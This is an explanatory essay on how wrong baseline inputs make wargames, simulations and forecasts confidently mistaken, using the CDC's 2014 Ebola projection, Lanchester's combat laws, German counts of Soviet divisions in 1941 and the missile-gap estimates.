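# How wrong baseline inputs lead wargames and forecasts to confident but mistaken predictions

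## What a baseline input is, and what wargames and forecasts do with it

A baseline input is a value or fact that a wargame or forecast takes as given at the start, such as how many soldiers an enemy has, how often a missile hits, how many people a patient infects, or what an AI system can already do. Military staffs, health agencies and technology forecasters need such values before they can work anything out, and they rarely have time to check every one. An error in a value carries through to the result, which may look just as certain as if the value were correct. Governments use these results to plan campaigns, budgets and aid, so the error can affect their decisions.

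The names for these exercises overlap in ordinary speech. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a critique of American combat models published by the research organisation RAND, offers workable definitions. A model is a mathematical or otherwise rigorous representation of a system. A simulation is a model that represents some of the system's internal parts and describes how they interact over time. A wargame has human players who make some or all of the key decisions, on a map or at a computer. It usually needs a simulation or an umpire (a person or team) to determine the results of those decisions. Forecasters generally use "forecast" to mean a statement about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability. A forecast can come from a simulation, a trend line or somebody's judgement.

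### Where the inputs enter

In an invented siege, a garrison of 3,000 has to hold a town for ten days until relief comes. Intelligence puts the attackers at 6,000. Past battles suggest that every 1,000 attackers cause 20 casualties a day, and the staff expects the garrison to give up once it has lost half its people.

A simulation uses these numbers to calculate that the garrison loses 120 people a day, or 1,200 in ten days. That leaves 1,800, so the town holds. The two force sizes, the breaking point and the 20 casualties are all baseline inputs. The 20 is also an effectiveness coefficient, a number that converts a quantity of forces or weapons into an effect. The simulation also assumes that losses rise in proportion to the number of attackers and stay the same from day to day. This is a structural assumption, which concerns how the parts of a model relate rather than the value of a number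 in it.

In a wargame of the same siege, two people use the figure of 6,000. The umpire calculates each day's losses from it, and the player who commands the garrison reads it in the briefing and decides to stay put instead of slipping away at night. Players will have trouble noticing a false count during the game, because the umpire's results agree with the briefing.

An analyst who gives the town an 80% chance of holding has also assumed 6,000 attackers, perhaps without writing the number down. If there are really 9,000, the garrison loses 180 people a day and drops below half strength on the ninth day. The simulation, the game and the forecast are then all wrong because they started with too few attackers.

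### Four ways to be wrong

The miscount is a false input. Everything else in the calculation could be correct.

Suppose instead that the count of 6,000 was right, but the attackers bring up heavy guns on the fifth day and casualties double from then on. The garrison again drops below half strength on the ninth day. This time the mistake is the structural assumption that losses stay constant. Anyone who knows only that the town fell on day nine can't tell the two errors apart, and has to check the inputs one by one.

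A sound forecast can also miss by chance. Towns with an 80% chance of holding should fall one time in five, so a single fall is weak evidence against the analyst. Analysts need many such forecasts to check whether about 80% of them come true.

The remaining case is the conditional projection, which states what would follow if certain conditions held but doesn't claim that they will. An example is "If no relief comes, the garrison will drop below half strength on day thirteen." If relief arrives on day ten, most of the projection goes untested, so it has neither failed nor passed. Its makers can blame the relief for any difference between the projected and actual strength, but how good that excuse is depends on how much of the difference the relief caused.

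### The Ebola projection of September 2014

During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for under-reporting. The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases, including those in Guinea, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017).

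CDC's projections assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour. According to the Press Herald, the agency's leaders had asked Meltzer how bad things could get if nobody did anything, and how much more aid could slow the epidemic. The paper says that its higher projections would become "very unlikely" once the promised aid arrived, and CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) describes the estimates as "a warning and a call to action". Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, referred to a worst-case scenario, but a few months later Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* dropped the condition and said CDC had predicted up to 1.4 million infections. By then the agency's director, Tom Frieden, had told a Senate hearing that he did not expect the projections to come true (Medical Xpress, 2014).

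So this was a conditional projection, and its condition did not hold. How much of the gap that explains depends on how the spreadsheet worked. It sorted patients into those in treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions (including safe burial), and those at home without effective isolation. A patient without isolation infected 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in all. A patient in either of the other groups infected fewer than 0.2 in all. The modellers adjusted the share of patients in each group, the transmission risks and the number of imported cases until the curve matched the reports up to late August, judging the fit by eye. Then they ran the spreadsheet forward. Reported cases were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, they would double just over seven times in the 145 days to 20 January, multiplying the starting number by about 150.

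The under-reporting factor of 2.5 looks like the weakest input, because it rests on one day in one country and partly on expert opinion. Meltzer and colleagues got it by comparing the model's estimate of 143 hospital beds occupied by Liberian patients on 28 August with the 320 that experts believed were in use. (The ratio of those two numbers is nearer 2.2. With a factor of 2.5, the model gives 367 beds.) Later estimates were still fairly close to it. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* estimates that by mid-August official counts had captured 30% of cases in Montserrado, the county around the capital, with a range of 15% to 48%, and cites an independent estimate of 34%. Both imply a factor of about 3. The factor does not affect the gap between 550,000 and 28,610, because both are numbers of reported cases. It matters only if someone compares 1.4 million, an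 estimate of all cases, with the 28,610 reported cases, which makes the gap 49-fold instead of 19-fold.

Splitting the totals by country and date reveals more. The September figures below come from the original paper, the October ones from Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), and the December ones from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

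| Country and date (2014) | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Liberia, 31 October | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The starting values were accurate to within 9%. All of the later overestimate comes from Liberia. Sierra Leone had about a quarter more cases than projected, even though the response reached that country too. That looks like an input error in the opposite direction, a growth rate set too low, which isn't visible in the combined total.

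Washington and Meltzer tried to measure the effect of the response in Liberia. They estimated that from 23 September to the end of October, 55% of patients were in treatment units or in community settings with precautions. When they moved all of those patients into the group without isolation and reran the model, it produced 9,097 additional cases. The gap between projected and reported cases on 31 October was about 16,500, so isolation accounts for roughly 55% of it. I would not rely on the exact share, because CDC was evaluating its own work with the same model. But even by the agency's estimate, isolation does not explain about 7,400 of the cases in the gap.

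The most likely explanation for much of the remainder is structural. Chowell and colleagues found that district outbreaks mostly grew more slowly than exponentially, even during their first few generations of infection. Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, followed this pattern before any large intervention. People changed their behaviour, and the virus kept reaching households it had already infected. The slowdown was hidden in national totals because they combined local outbreaks that had started at different times. By 28 September, another group's forecasts that assumed no change, in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, had exceeded Liberia's reported cases for six weeks in a row. *Use of Capture–Recapture to Estimate Underreporting of Ebola Virus Disease* (Gignoux, Idowu and colleagues, 2015) dates the peak of Liberia's outbreak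 to September, the month in which the projection appeared.

When frightened people stop touching the sick, the resulting forecast error is hard to classify. CDC's projection was conditional on behaviour not changing, so their caution broke the condition. But if such caution is nearly certain in a bad epidemic, a model that can't include it has a structural flaw, even if the omission is stated as a condition. The model could have been built differently. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* let rates of hospitalisation and safe burial change over time. Meltzer and colleagues themselves warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but published one that ran almost five months past their last data.

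Luck is harder to rule out, since all the forecasts concern one epidemic. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) found that 18 of 22 published forecasts that assumed no change in the response were too high. But forecasts in the same review that restrained growth in some way had errors about 90% smaller, which suggests that the error came from the models' structure. Input error, then, explains almost none of the gap in reported cases. The response explains perhaps half of Liberia's gap up to October, and the assumption of continued exponential growth explains most of the rest. By January, compounding makes any percentage split unreliable.

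### Exploring and predicting

Many wargamers would object to being grouped with forecasters. They see a game as a way for players to explore what an opponent might try and which parts of a plan depend on each other. A second play with the same inputs may end differently because the players choose differently. Davis and Blumenthal make a similar argument about combat models in general, which they want people to treat less as "answer machines" than as "mechanisms for exploration".

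This seems right about what one play of a game can support, but it doesn't describe how people use the results. Often they have little else to go on. Davis and Blumenthal noted that the Pentagon had no experience base for much of its planning, and they expected computer simulations and games to replace many field exercises. Wargamers also want their games to influence decisions. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, defines a game's utility partly by whether people act on it with an observable effect on national security. Whatever the designers call the game, an official who moves money because of it is predicting that the real war would resemble it in the respects that matter.

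Caveats can also be misunderstood. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, CDC modellers Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues recall that people new to modelling had difficulty with the nature of assumptions, and that some might reject a whole model because someone had disputed one of them. Some organisers also prefer a game that gives a definite answer. Downes-Martin and colleagues worry about games that appear valid but mislead the decision maker, and they list conditions that favour such games: people who think they already know the answer, career pressure, and a field in which nobody expects to repeat a result exactly.

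Exploratory games also need accurate inputs. Players in the siege might discover that a night breakout works against 6,000 attackers, but with 9,000 there may be no gap in the ring. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that an independent board review a game's assumptions and capabilities data along with its design, which would make little sense if bad data didn't affect exploratory games.

### Three questions for a historical case

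Stories about wrong inputs are easier to compare if one asks in each case what value the planners used, what the true value was, and whether a different value would have changed the decision.

The planners' own papers from the time usually show what input they used, but later summaries may leave out important details. Someone who knew the Ebola projection only from the press, for example, would know the figure of 1.4 million but not the condition attached to it. The true value may take years to emerge, from enemy archives or better surveys, and sometimes it can only be narrowed to a range. It is hardest to establish whether the true value would have changed the decision, and accounts of famous failures tend to skip this question. Even a badly wrong input makes no difference if the planners would have done the same thing anyway.

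The under-reporting factor is such an input. CDC used 2.5, and the true figure around Monrovia in August was probably nearer 3, but half a million reported cases would have been an emergency even without correcting for under-reporting. The growth assumption may have mattered more. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's role, calls the projection key to increasing the speed and scale of the response. Chowell and colleagues also think the dire early estimates were likely the catalyst for it. CDC's modellers are a little more cautious and mention other factors, including a United Nations assessment of needs. A model with slower growth might therefore have brought less aid, or brought it later. If so, the false assumption led to a better decision than a true one would have.

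Even a well-documented set of failures can't show how often failures happen. Suppose a historian collects ten campaigns that went badly after planners miscounted the enemy. There may have been only twelve campaigns with such miscounts, or there may have been a thousand, most of which ended well because the margin was wide or two errors cancelled out. The historian could easily miss those, because victories rarely prompt inquiries. The ten cases also leave out planners who counted correctly and lost anyway, so they can't show that miscounting makes defeat more likely, let alone by how much.

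To estimate a rate, one has to collect cases without regard to how they turned out. Chretien and colleagues did this for Ebola by searching for every published modelling study, so their "18 of 22" is a meaningful rate. Their count still leaves out unpublished forecasts, and it measures how often forecasts came out too high, not how often an input was false. A case chosen because it failed can still show that an error passed from an input into a decision, and how.

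## How an input error changes the answer, and why the answer still looks certain

How much a wrong input changes a result depends on the calculation that uses it. If an enemy force is 50 percent larger than the staff believes, a casualty estimate may be a third too low, a predicted victory may become a defeat, or nothing may change. The result can look certain in each case because the usual measures of certainty leave out doubt about the inputs.

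### Errors that multiply

The siege staff estimated 1,200 casualties by multiplying three inputs: 6,000 attackers, 20 casualties a day per thousand attackers, and ten days. Errors in the inputs multiply too. If there are actually 9,000 attackers, the true figure is 1,800. If each thousand also causes 30 casualties a day instead of 20, it is 2,700. Each of those two inputs was too low by a factor of 1.5, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.25.

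Errors in opposite directions offset each other. If three inputs are multiplied together and each is off by a factor of 1.5, the typical error in the product is about a factor of 2 when the directions are independent, and about 3.4 when all three errors are in the same direction. An anxious staff choosing all three inputs could easily push them the same way. This is a reason to be careful with estimates like Britain's pre-war forecasts of air-raid casualties, which multiplied tons of bombs by casualties per ton.

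Correcting one of two offsetting errors can make an estimate worse. Suppose the staff has the number of attackers 1.5 times too high and the casualties per thousand 1.5 times too low, so the estimate of total casualties is right. If the staff then uses better intelligence to correct only the number of attackers, the total becomes 1.5 times too low.

### Lanchester's square law

The number of attackers stayed the same throughout the siege, but in a battle each side's losses reduce the fire it can return, so an error in the starting numbers can grow as the fighting goes on. Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia independently described this process with equations during the First World War, and military analysts still use versions of them to calculate losses.

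Call the two sides Blue and Red, as wargamers usually do, and let *B* and *R* be the numbers still fighting. Each Blue soldier puts *b* Red soldiers out of action per hour, and each Red soldier puts *r* Blue soldiers out of action. The losses are then

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other so that time drops out. That leaves *bB* d*B* = *rR* d*R*, and integrating both sides gives

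*bB*² − *rR*² = constant.

Since the constant can't change sign, only the side that starts with the larger term can have anyone left at the end. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its size. Size is squared because a larger force does more damage and also takes longer to wear down.

If soldiers on both sides are equally effective, 1,000 Blue soldiers beat 800 Red ones and have √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 left. If Red actually has 1,200, Red destroys the whole Blue force and has about 663 left. Undercounting Red by a third therefore leads to a forecast of a comfortable Blue victory.

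A mistake about the number of soldiers changes the result more here than a mistake of the same size about their effectiveness. If Red has 1.5 times as many soldiers as Blue thinks, it has 2.25 times the strength Blue expects, but if each Red soldier is 1.5 times as effective as Blue thinks, Red has only 1.5 times the expected strength. Errors also matter more when the battle is closer. With 800 Red soldiers, adding one more reduces Blue's survivors by about 1.3. With 950, it reduces them by about 3, and with 990, by 7.

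All of this assumes that every soldier can shoot at any enemy. In one of MacKay's examples, a force with twice the numbers beats an opponent whose soldiers are three times as effective, since 2² is more than 3. But with the same numbers and effectiveness coefficients, the smaller force wins and keeps nearly 60% of its soldiers if it can fight the two halves of the larger one in turn. Lanchester's linear law applies instead to hand-to-hand combat, and to fire into an area where the shooters can't see their targets. Under that law, strength is proportional to number, so Blue's 1,000 would beat 800 with only 200 left.

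### How well the law describes real battles

Researchers usually judge how well an equation fits by R², the share of the variation in losses that it accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law had an R² of 0.994. The linear law had an R² of 0.90, and the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, had 0.94. Because the other two laws also fit well, a high R² doesn't show that the square law is the right one.

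Large land battles fit much worse. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the three laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that their R² values were around 0.1 for Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the soldiers fighting each day, the linear law reached 0.62 and the square law 0.29. Splitting the battle into four phases raised all three laws to about 0.8, but simply using the average losses in each phase did equally well.

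Pincombe and colleagues' own analysis is stronger evidence against the square law. At Kursk the ratio of Soviet to German losses rose when the Soviets had relatively more soldiers, whereas the square law implies that it should fall. They also found that for most of the battle the Germans' daily use of small-arms ammunition was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting. The equations use the number of soldiers as a stand-in for the number of shooters, so one of their first assumptions fails.

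Studies of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 disagree about which attrition law fits. Bracken analysed ten days of the campaign and favoured the linear law, while Hartley favoured a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

MacKay expects the equations to fit battle data poorly. Armies seldom collect good daily records in the constant, tactically blind slaughter that the equations describe, and the good records that exist tend to cover many small engagements. He still values the model for teaching, but he considers versions with fitted exponents of little use for predicting a particular battle, because the best values vary so much from one battle to the next. The 600 and the 663 follow from the equations, and nobody should expect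 them in a real fight.

Lucas and Turkes add that with the right coefficients, any of the three laws gives about the same result. An analyst who fits an effectiveness coefficient to a past battle may therefore get a number that compensates for a false structural assumption, and there is no reason to expect it to compensate correctly in the next battle.

### Exponential growth

A quantity that starts at *N* and doubles every *d* days reaches a target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*N*) days. If the true starting level is *k* times the assumed one, the date moves by log₂(*k*) doubling times, however distant the target is. An error of a factor of 2 in the starting level moves the date by one doubling time, and a factor of 10 moves it by 3.3. In the Ebola projection, where reported cases doubled about every 20 days, correcting for under-reporting by a factor of 2.5 moves the date for reaching any given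 number of cases only 26 days earlier.

An error in the growth rate causes a larger error in the forecast the further ahead the forecast extends. If a forecaster assumes that cases double every 20 days and they really double every 25, the predicted count rises further above the true count each day.

| Days ahead | Projected growth | True growth | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.3 times |
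| 80 | 16-fold | 9-fold | 1.7 times |
| 145 | 152-fold | 56-fold | 2.7 times |
| 290 | about 23,000-fold | about 3,100-fold | 7.5 times |

Each doubling takes five days longer than expected, so after four doublings the forecast is 20 days early, the same as if the starting level had been wrong by a factor of 2. After more than four doublings, the growth-rate error is the larger of the two. This matters for anyone extrapolating a long way from measured doubling times, as some forecasters of AI capability do.

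An error in counting cases can also cause an error in the growth rate. If health workers always miss the same share of cases, the reported curve is too low but has the right doubling time. If they find half the cases at the start and nearly all of them later, reported cases double about one more time than real cases did. A forecaster who fits a curve to those reports will project growth that is too fast.

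### Thresholds

The besieged garrison gives up once it has lost 1,500 of its 3,000 people. In ten days, it loses 1,480 against 7,400 attackers and holds, but against 7,600 it loses 1,520 and the town falls. An error of less than 3% in the number of attackers therefore reverses the outcome.

But the staff assumed 6,000. If the true number is 7,400, the count was off by 1,400, yet the town still holds. A large error can leave the outcome unchanged and a small one can reverse it, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance unless one also knows how far the assumed value is from the threshold. Lanchester's equations also have a threshold, at the point where the two sides are equal in strength.

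Wargames contain many thresholds, because umpires have to decide whether a ship sinks or a bridge stays open. A slightly wrong hit rate can change one of these decisions, and the change affects the rest of the game. If an umpire rules that the bridge is down, for example, the players plan around its loss.

### Where the false certainty comes from

Real battles involve luck, so a simulation usually runs many times with different random events. Suppose it picks casualties one at a time, with Lanchester's equations giving the odds of which side loses the next soldier. At 1,000 against 1,000, the original equations imply that both sides shrink to zero together. In the random version, a side that gets ahead early is more likely to inflict the next loss, and the winner has about 190 soldiers left on average. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*, Brian McCue's book *Beyond Lanchester*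 shows that the square law is unstable and that the ending it predicts is one of the least likely.

Adding luck in this way does not account for uncertainty about the inputs. If Blue has 1,000 soldiers and the analyst assumes that Red has 800, Blue wins practically every run. If the analyst instead lets Red's number vary from 700 to 1,300, with every number equally likely, Blue wins about half the time.

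The law of total variance explains the difference. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. For a result *Y* that depends on an input *X*,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *X*]).

The term E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] is the spread due to luck. It is the variance of the result at each fixed value of the input, averaged over those values. The term Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) is the spread due to the input. It measures how much the average result changes as the input changes. An analyst who fixes the input at one value removes this second term.

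In the example, if a Blue win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the total variance is 0.25 when Red's number is unknown. Luck contributes about 0.024 of that, and not knowing Red's number contributes about 0.226, or nine-tenths. Fixing Red at 800 removes the nine-tenths and leaves only the variance from luck at 800 against 1,000, which is close to zero because the battle is so one-sided.

The range of 700 to 1,300 is centred on 1,000, so comparing it with a fixed 800 changes the best guess as well as the spread. But widening the spread alone also changes the result. If Red may have anything from 500 to 1,100, a range centred on 800, Blue loses about one time in six, while the simulation with a fixed 800 shows no losses. Fixing an input does little harm when no plausible value would change the result. A range of 700 to 900, for example, would justify near-certainty.

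A wrong input can also shift all the results without widening their spread. *Robust Output Analysis with Monte-Carlo Methodology* (2022) treats a shift in a simulation's outputs separately from a change in their scale. The law of total variance concerns only the spread, so an analyst who uses a range of input values in the wrong place still gets a wrong answer.

Running the model more times doesn't correct a wrong input. Suppose the analyst assumes 950 Reds, and Blue wins about 98% of the time. The margin of error on that percentage is about 3 points with 100 runs and about 0.3 points with 10,000. If Red really has 1,050, Blue's chance of winning is about 3%, and the extra runs have only narrowed the margin around the wrong percentage.

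*A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) expresses the total uncertainty in a simulation's estimate as the sum of two variances, one from the simulation and one from its inputs. More runs shrink the simulation variance toward zero, but the input variance shrinks that far only with more real-world data. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, warn that input error can overwhelm simulation error, and that ignoring it may lead to "unfounded confidence". They estimate how much of the total comes from the inputs, so that an analyst can tell whether more runs are worth the time. Their method needs a sample of real observations for each input, such as recorded waiting times in a queue, which a military staff with one disputed count of enemy soldiers does not have.

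More data may not help if it has the same gap. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates error that shrinks as a sample grows from error that remains at any sample size. Suppose scouts can observe only 80% of the enemy's companies, and 70% of those are at full strength. If nobody knows anything about the hidden companies, the share of all companies at full strength could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. Observing more companies won't narrow that range while a fifth of them stay hidden. Reporting 70% means assuming that the hidden companies are like the visible ones, but an enemy has good reason to make them differ.

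The economist Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". One variety is "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions from people who started with different assumptions. In the Blue and Red example, an analyst who fixes Red at 800 is sure that Blue will win, and one who fixes it at 1,200 is just as sure that Red will. More runs would make both analysts surer without reducing their disagreement. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds dueling certitudes, among other kinds of incredible certitude, in American debate about climate change.

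### When models or experts agree

People who doubt one estimate often ask for several. Averaging them reduces the errors each analyst makes separately, but not an error they all share. Suppose ten analysts estimate Red's strength, and each makes a separate error of about 100 soldiers. With no other error, their average would typically be off by about 32. If they all started from the same intelligence report, and that report is typically off by 150, the average would typically be off by about 153. Using ten thousand analysts would reduce that only to about 150.

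The analysts can't detect the report's error by comparing their estimates, because they all share it. Their estimates differ by about 100 because of their individual errors. Agreement shows that they read the report in similar ways. It is some evidence that no one analyst made an arithmetic mistake, but almost none about whether the report is right.

Models can also share a data source. When researchers fit the three Lanchester laws to the same battle, the laws give similar results because fitting adjusts each one to match the same losses. Their agreement therefore doesn't count as three separate confirmations.

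The evidence against the square law needs the same scrutiny. *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, counts nine "separate and independent" tests, none of which could establish the law. Researchers outside the institute carried out eight of them without its knowledge. But all nine used data that the institute had developed, and several concern the same two battles, Kursk and the Ardennes. Nine tests protect well against one team's faulty statistics, but less well against a flaw in the records or in how the institute compiled them. The law's weak record on large land battles is still fairly convincing evidence against it, but weaker evidence than nine independent failures would be.

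In politics, an uncertain estimate can become the standard figure. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives an example from the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. In 2017, the office and a congressional tax committee estimated that a health-care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Both parties use such estimates and most news reports accept them, so seeing the same figure in several newspapers does not independently confirm it.

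Manski also reports why officials and researchers prefer single numbers. A former CBO director told him that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its estimates, and an economist objected to his ranges, saying that clients need one number. Using a common figure doesn't make it more accurate, though it does let legislators argue about a bill without first arguing about the arithmetic.

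### Detail and computation

A large simulation can look precise just because it contains many events. If 10 missiles each have a 50% chance of hitting, the number of hits will usually be between 2 and 8. With 1,000 missiles, it will usually be between about 470 and 530, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The range has narrowed from 20–80% of the missiles to about 47–53%, though nobody has learned anything more about them. If the true chance is 40%, the likely number of hits is about 400, well outside the predicted range, because the error in the hit rate applies to every missile and doesn't cancel out.

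A more detailed model also needs more inputs. A model that follows each ship and aircraft needs values for how every type detects, moves and shoots. The detail may improve the answer if the analyst has good data for these values, but if most of them are guesses, there are more places for the model to be wrong and the guesses are harder for readers to find.

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) argues that players in military games often accept a computer model's answer without question, a habit known as automation bias. When a human umpire decides whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile attack, players can ask for the reasons and dispute them. Compton and colleagues worry most about models that need programmed behaviour for every enemy ship and aircraft, because assumptions about the enemy then compound across thousands of ships and aircraft over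 days of simulated combat. They call the effect an "illusion of precision".

All three work on wargames at the US Naval War College and were replying to critics who want more computation in its games. They give examples but don't measure how often players defer to a computer. Human umpires can also be confidently wrong, and rerunning a computer model with a different hit rate is much easier than repeating a week-long game. Experts at the college agree in advance on the probabilities for common engagements, and umpires look them up in a table during games. This makes the inputs easier to inspect, but if a probability is wrong, every game that uses the table will contain the same mistake.

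A forecast can also come to seem more certain after the modellers have finished. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* is an interview study of how a model from Sheffield influenced British debate on a minimum price for alcohol. Many interviewees thought the debate had not adequately conveyed the model's uncertainty. One academic didn't expect ministers to recite error margins, but wanted some acknowledgement that the predicted number of lives saved came from a model. Those responsible for communicating the findings knew the risk of sounding too certain but found uncertainty hard to explain.

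### The case for fixing an input

An analyst could reasonably reply that the simulation shows what happens if Red has 800 soldiers, which is true whatever Red's real strength, and that it was never meant to estimate that strength. Analysts have to hold some inputs fixed to see how the others affect the result, and they could not finish a forecast that treated every input as unknown. A commander with better intelligence can ask for another run with a different number.

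Manski considers a related defence, that choosing one possible state of the world and acting as if it were true makes deciding easier. He accepts this, but points out that the decision may be worse if the assumption isn't credible. He concludes that the practice has at most a limited use.

The reply works only as long as the result is stated with its condition. An analyst who uses this conditional projection to recommend an attack is forecasting that Blue will win, and needs evidence that Red has about 800.

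A result that depends on a long list of conditions may be correct but describe a situation that will probably never arise. If it depends on 20 inputs, and each has an independent 90% chance of being close enough to the truth, the chance that all of them are is about 12%. Small errors in some inputs may not matter, but the reader can't tell from the list alone which inputs those are.

A decision maker can still use a conditional result by asking how likely the condition is. Suppose Blue has a 98% chance of winning if the count is right, and intelligence officers think there is a 70% chance that it is. Those two estimates alone put Blue's overall chance of winning between 69% and 99%. To narrow the range, somebody has to estimate Blue's chance of winning if the count is wrong.

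## Forces counted wrongly

Military staffs usually take the size of an enemy force from an order of battle, an estimate of which units the force has and how many people are in them. Intelligence officers can count too many or too few people. They also have to decide who belongs to the enemy's forces and which unit to count them in, and a mistake on either point can make an accurate count misleading. Such mistakes affected Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, American estimates of Soviet missiles, NATO's plans for Europe, and the Vietnam War.

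### Germany and the Soviet army, 1941

In July 1940, Hitler asked the commander of his army to study a campaign against the Soviet Union. According to the US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), which draws on German military records, the discussion started from the assumption that Germany would need 80 to 100 divisions (formations of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers) and that the Soviets had 50 to 75 good ones in Europe. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. Seven weeks later Franz Halder, chief of the Army General Staff, wrote in his diary that the army had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360 (quoted in Megargee, *Rejecting Catastrophe*). Halder thought the new divisions were badly armed by German standards and often badly led, but he acknowledged that "they are there."

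Many of the 160 divisions that German intelligence appeared to have overlooked didn't exist in June. According to an unsigned article on the history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviets called up 5.3 million reservists by the end of that month. Over the summer they moved 97 existing divisions west and created at least 194 new ones. Some of these arrived after Halder wrote his entry, and his running count may include divisions that the Germans had already destroyed, so these figures don't show how many the staff had missed at the start.

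The figure of 200 may have been fairly close on the day of the invasion. The larger error was to treat it as the whole force that Germany would have to defeat, much as the siege simulation kept the number of attackers constant. A better count in June would not have corrected this structural assumption. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* also concludes that German intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet ability to raise and equip new divisions. The intelligence officers knew little about the Soviet army. In one German document quoted there, the writer thought that the Soviet forces "probably" had a general staff, but had no details about it.

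The Germans had a chance to notice the problem beforehand. In late 1940 General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's assistant chief of staff for operations since September, tested the plan in war games. Few armies had more experience with them, and *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) credits the Germans with inventing the modern war game. The most detailed accounts of these games come from hobby history sites and need some caution. According to WW2 Clash's *Paulus Develops Marcks Plan*, Paulus doubted the intelligence division's figure of 202 Soviet divisions, raised it to 226, and then found it very hard to defeat the Soviets before winter. Weapons and Warfare describes map exercises in early December in which German forces got stuck in the middle of Russia while the enemy massed for a counteroffensive. The staff concluded that its forces were barely sufficient.

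If the account of Paulus's change is right, adding 12% to the enemy's divisions was enough to put a quick victory in doubt. Halder later counted 78% more divisions than the original figure, so the games produced a useful warning even though their input was still much too low.

The order of events suggests that a true count would not have stopped the invasion. On 29 July 1940, months before the games, the armed forces' operations chief told his planners that Hitler had decided to invade. Hitler issued the invasion directive on 18 December, after the games had shown how thin the margin was. The army also went ahead despite expecting more casualties than it could replace. In May 1941, Halder expected 275,000 casualties in the opening battles and another 200,000 in September, but the army had only 385,000 replacements.

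A higher estimate of Soviet strength would more likely have led Hitler to ask for a larger army than to cancel the war, which he regarded as inevitable. There is some evidence that it might have changed his mind. He said that the campaign made sense only if Germany smashed the Soviet Union in one blow, and he allowed five months for it. A believable forecast of 360 divisions would have contradicted that condition. Practical objections could also move him. He gave up the idea of invading in autumn 1940 after Field Marshal Keitel pointed out the difficulties of a winter campaign and the poor roads and railways in Poland. But he only postponed the invasion, and he ordered 40 more divisions for it.

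### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building ICBMs much faster than the United States was. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

US intelligence agencies gave their shared view of the Soviet force in National Intelligence Estimates, where an agency that disagreed could add a footnote. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts the agencies had made a year earlier. The next estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), came out in June. In September the agencies replaced its missile figures with those in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which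 the State Department has since published.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Historians generally put the real force in 1961 at a handful of launchers, so even the September range was probably too high.

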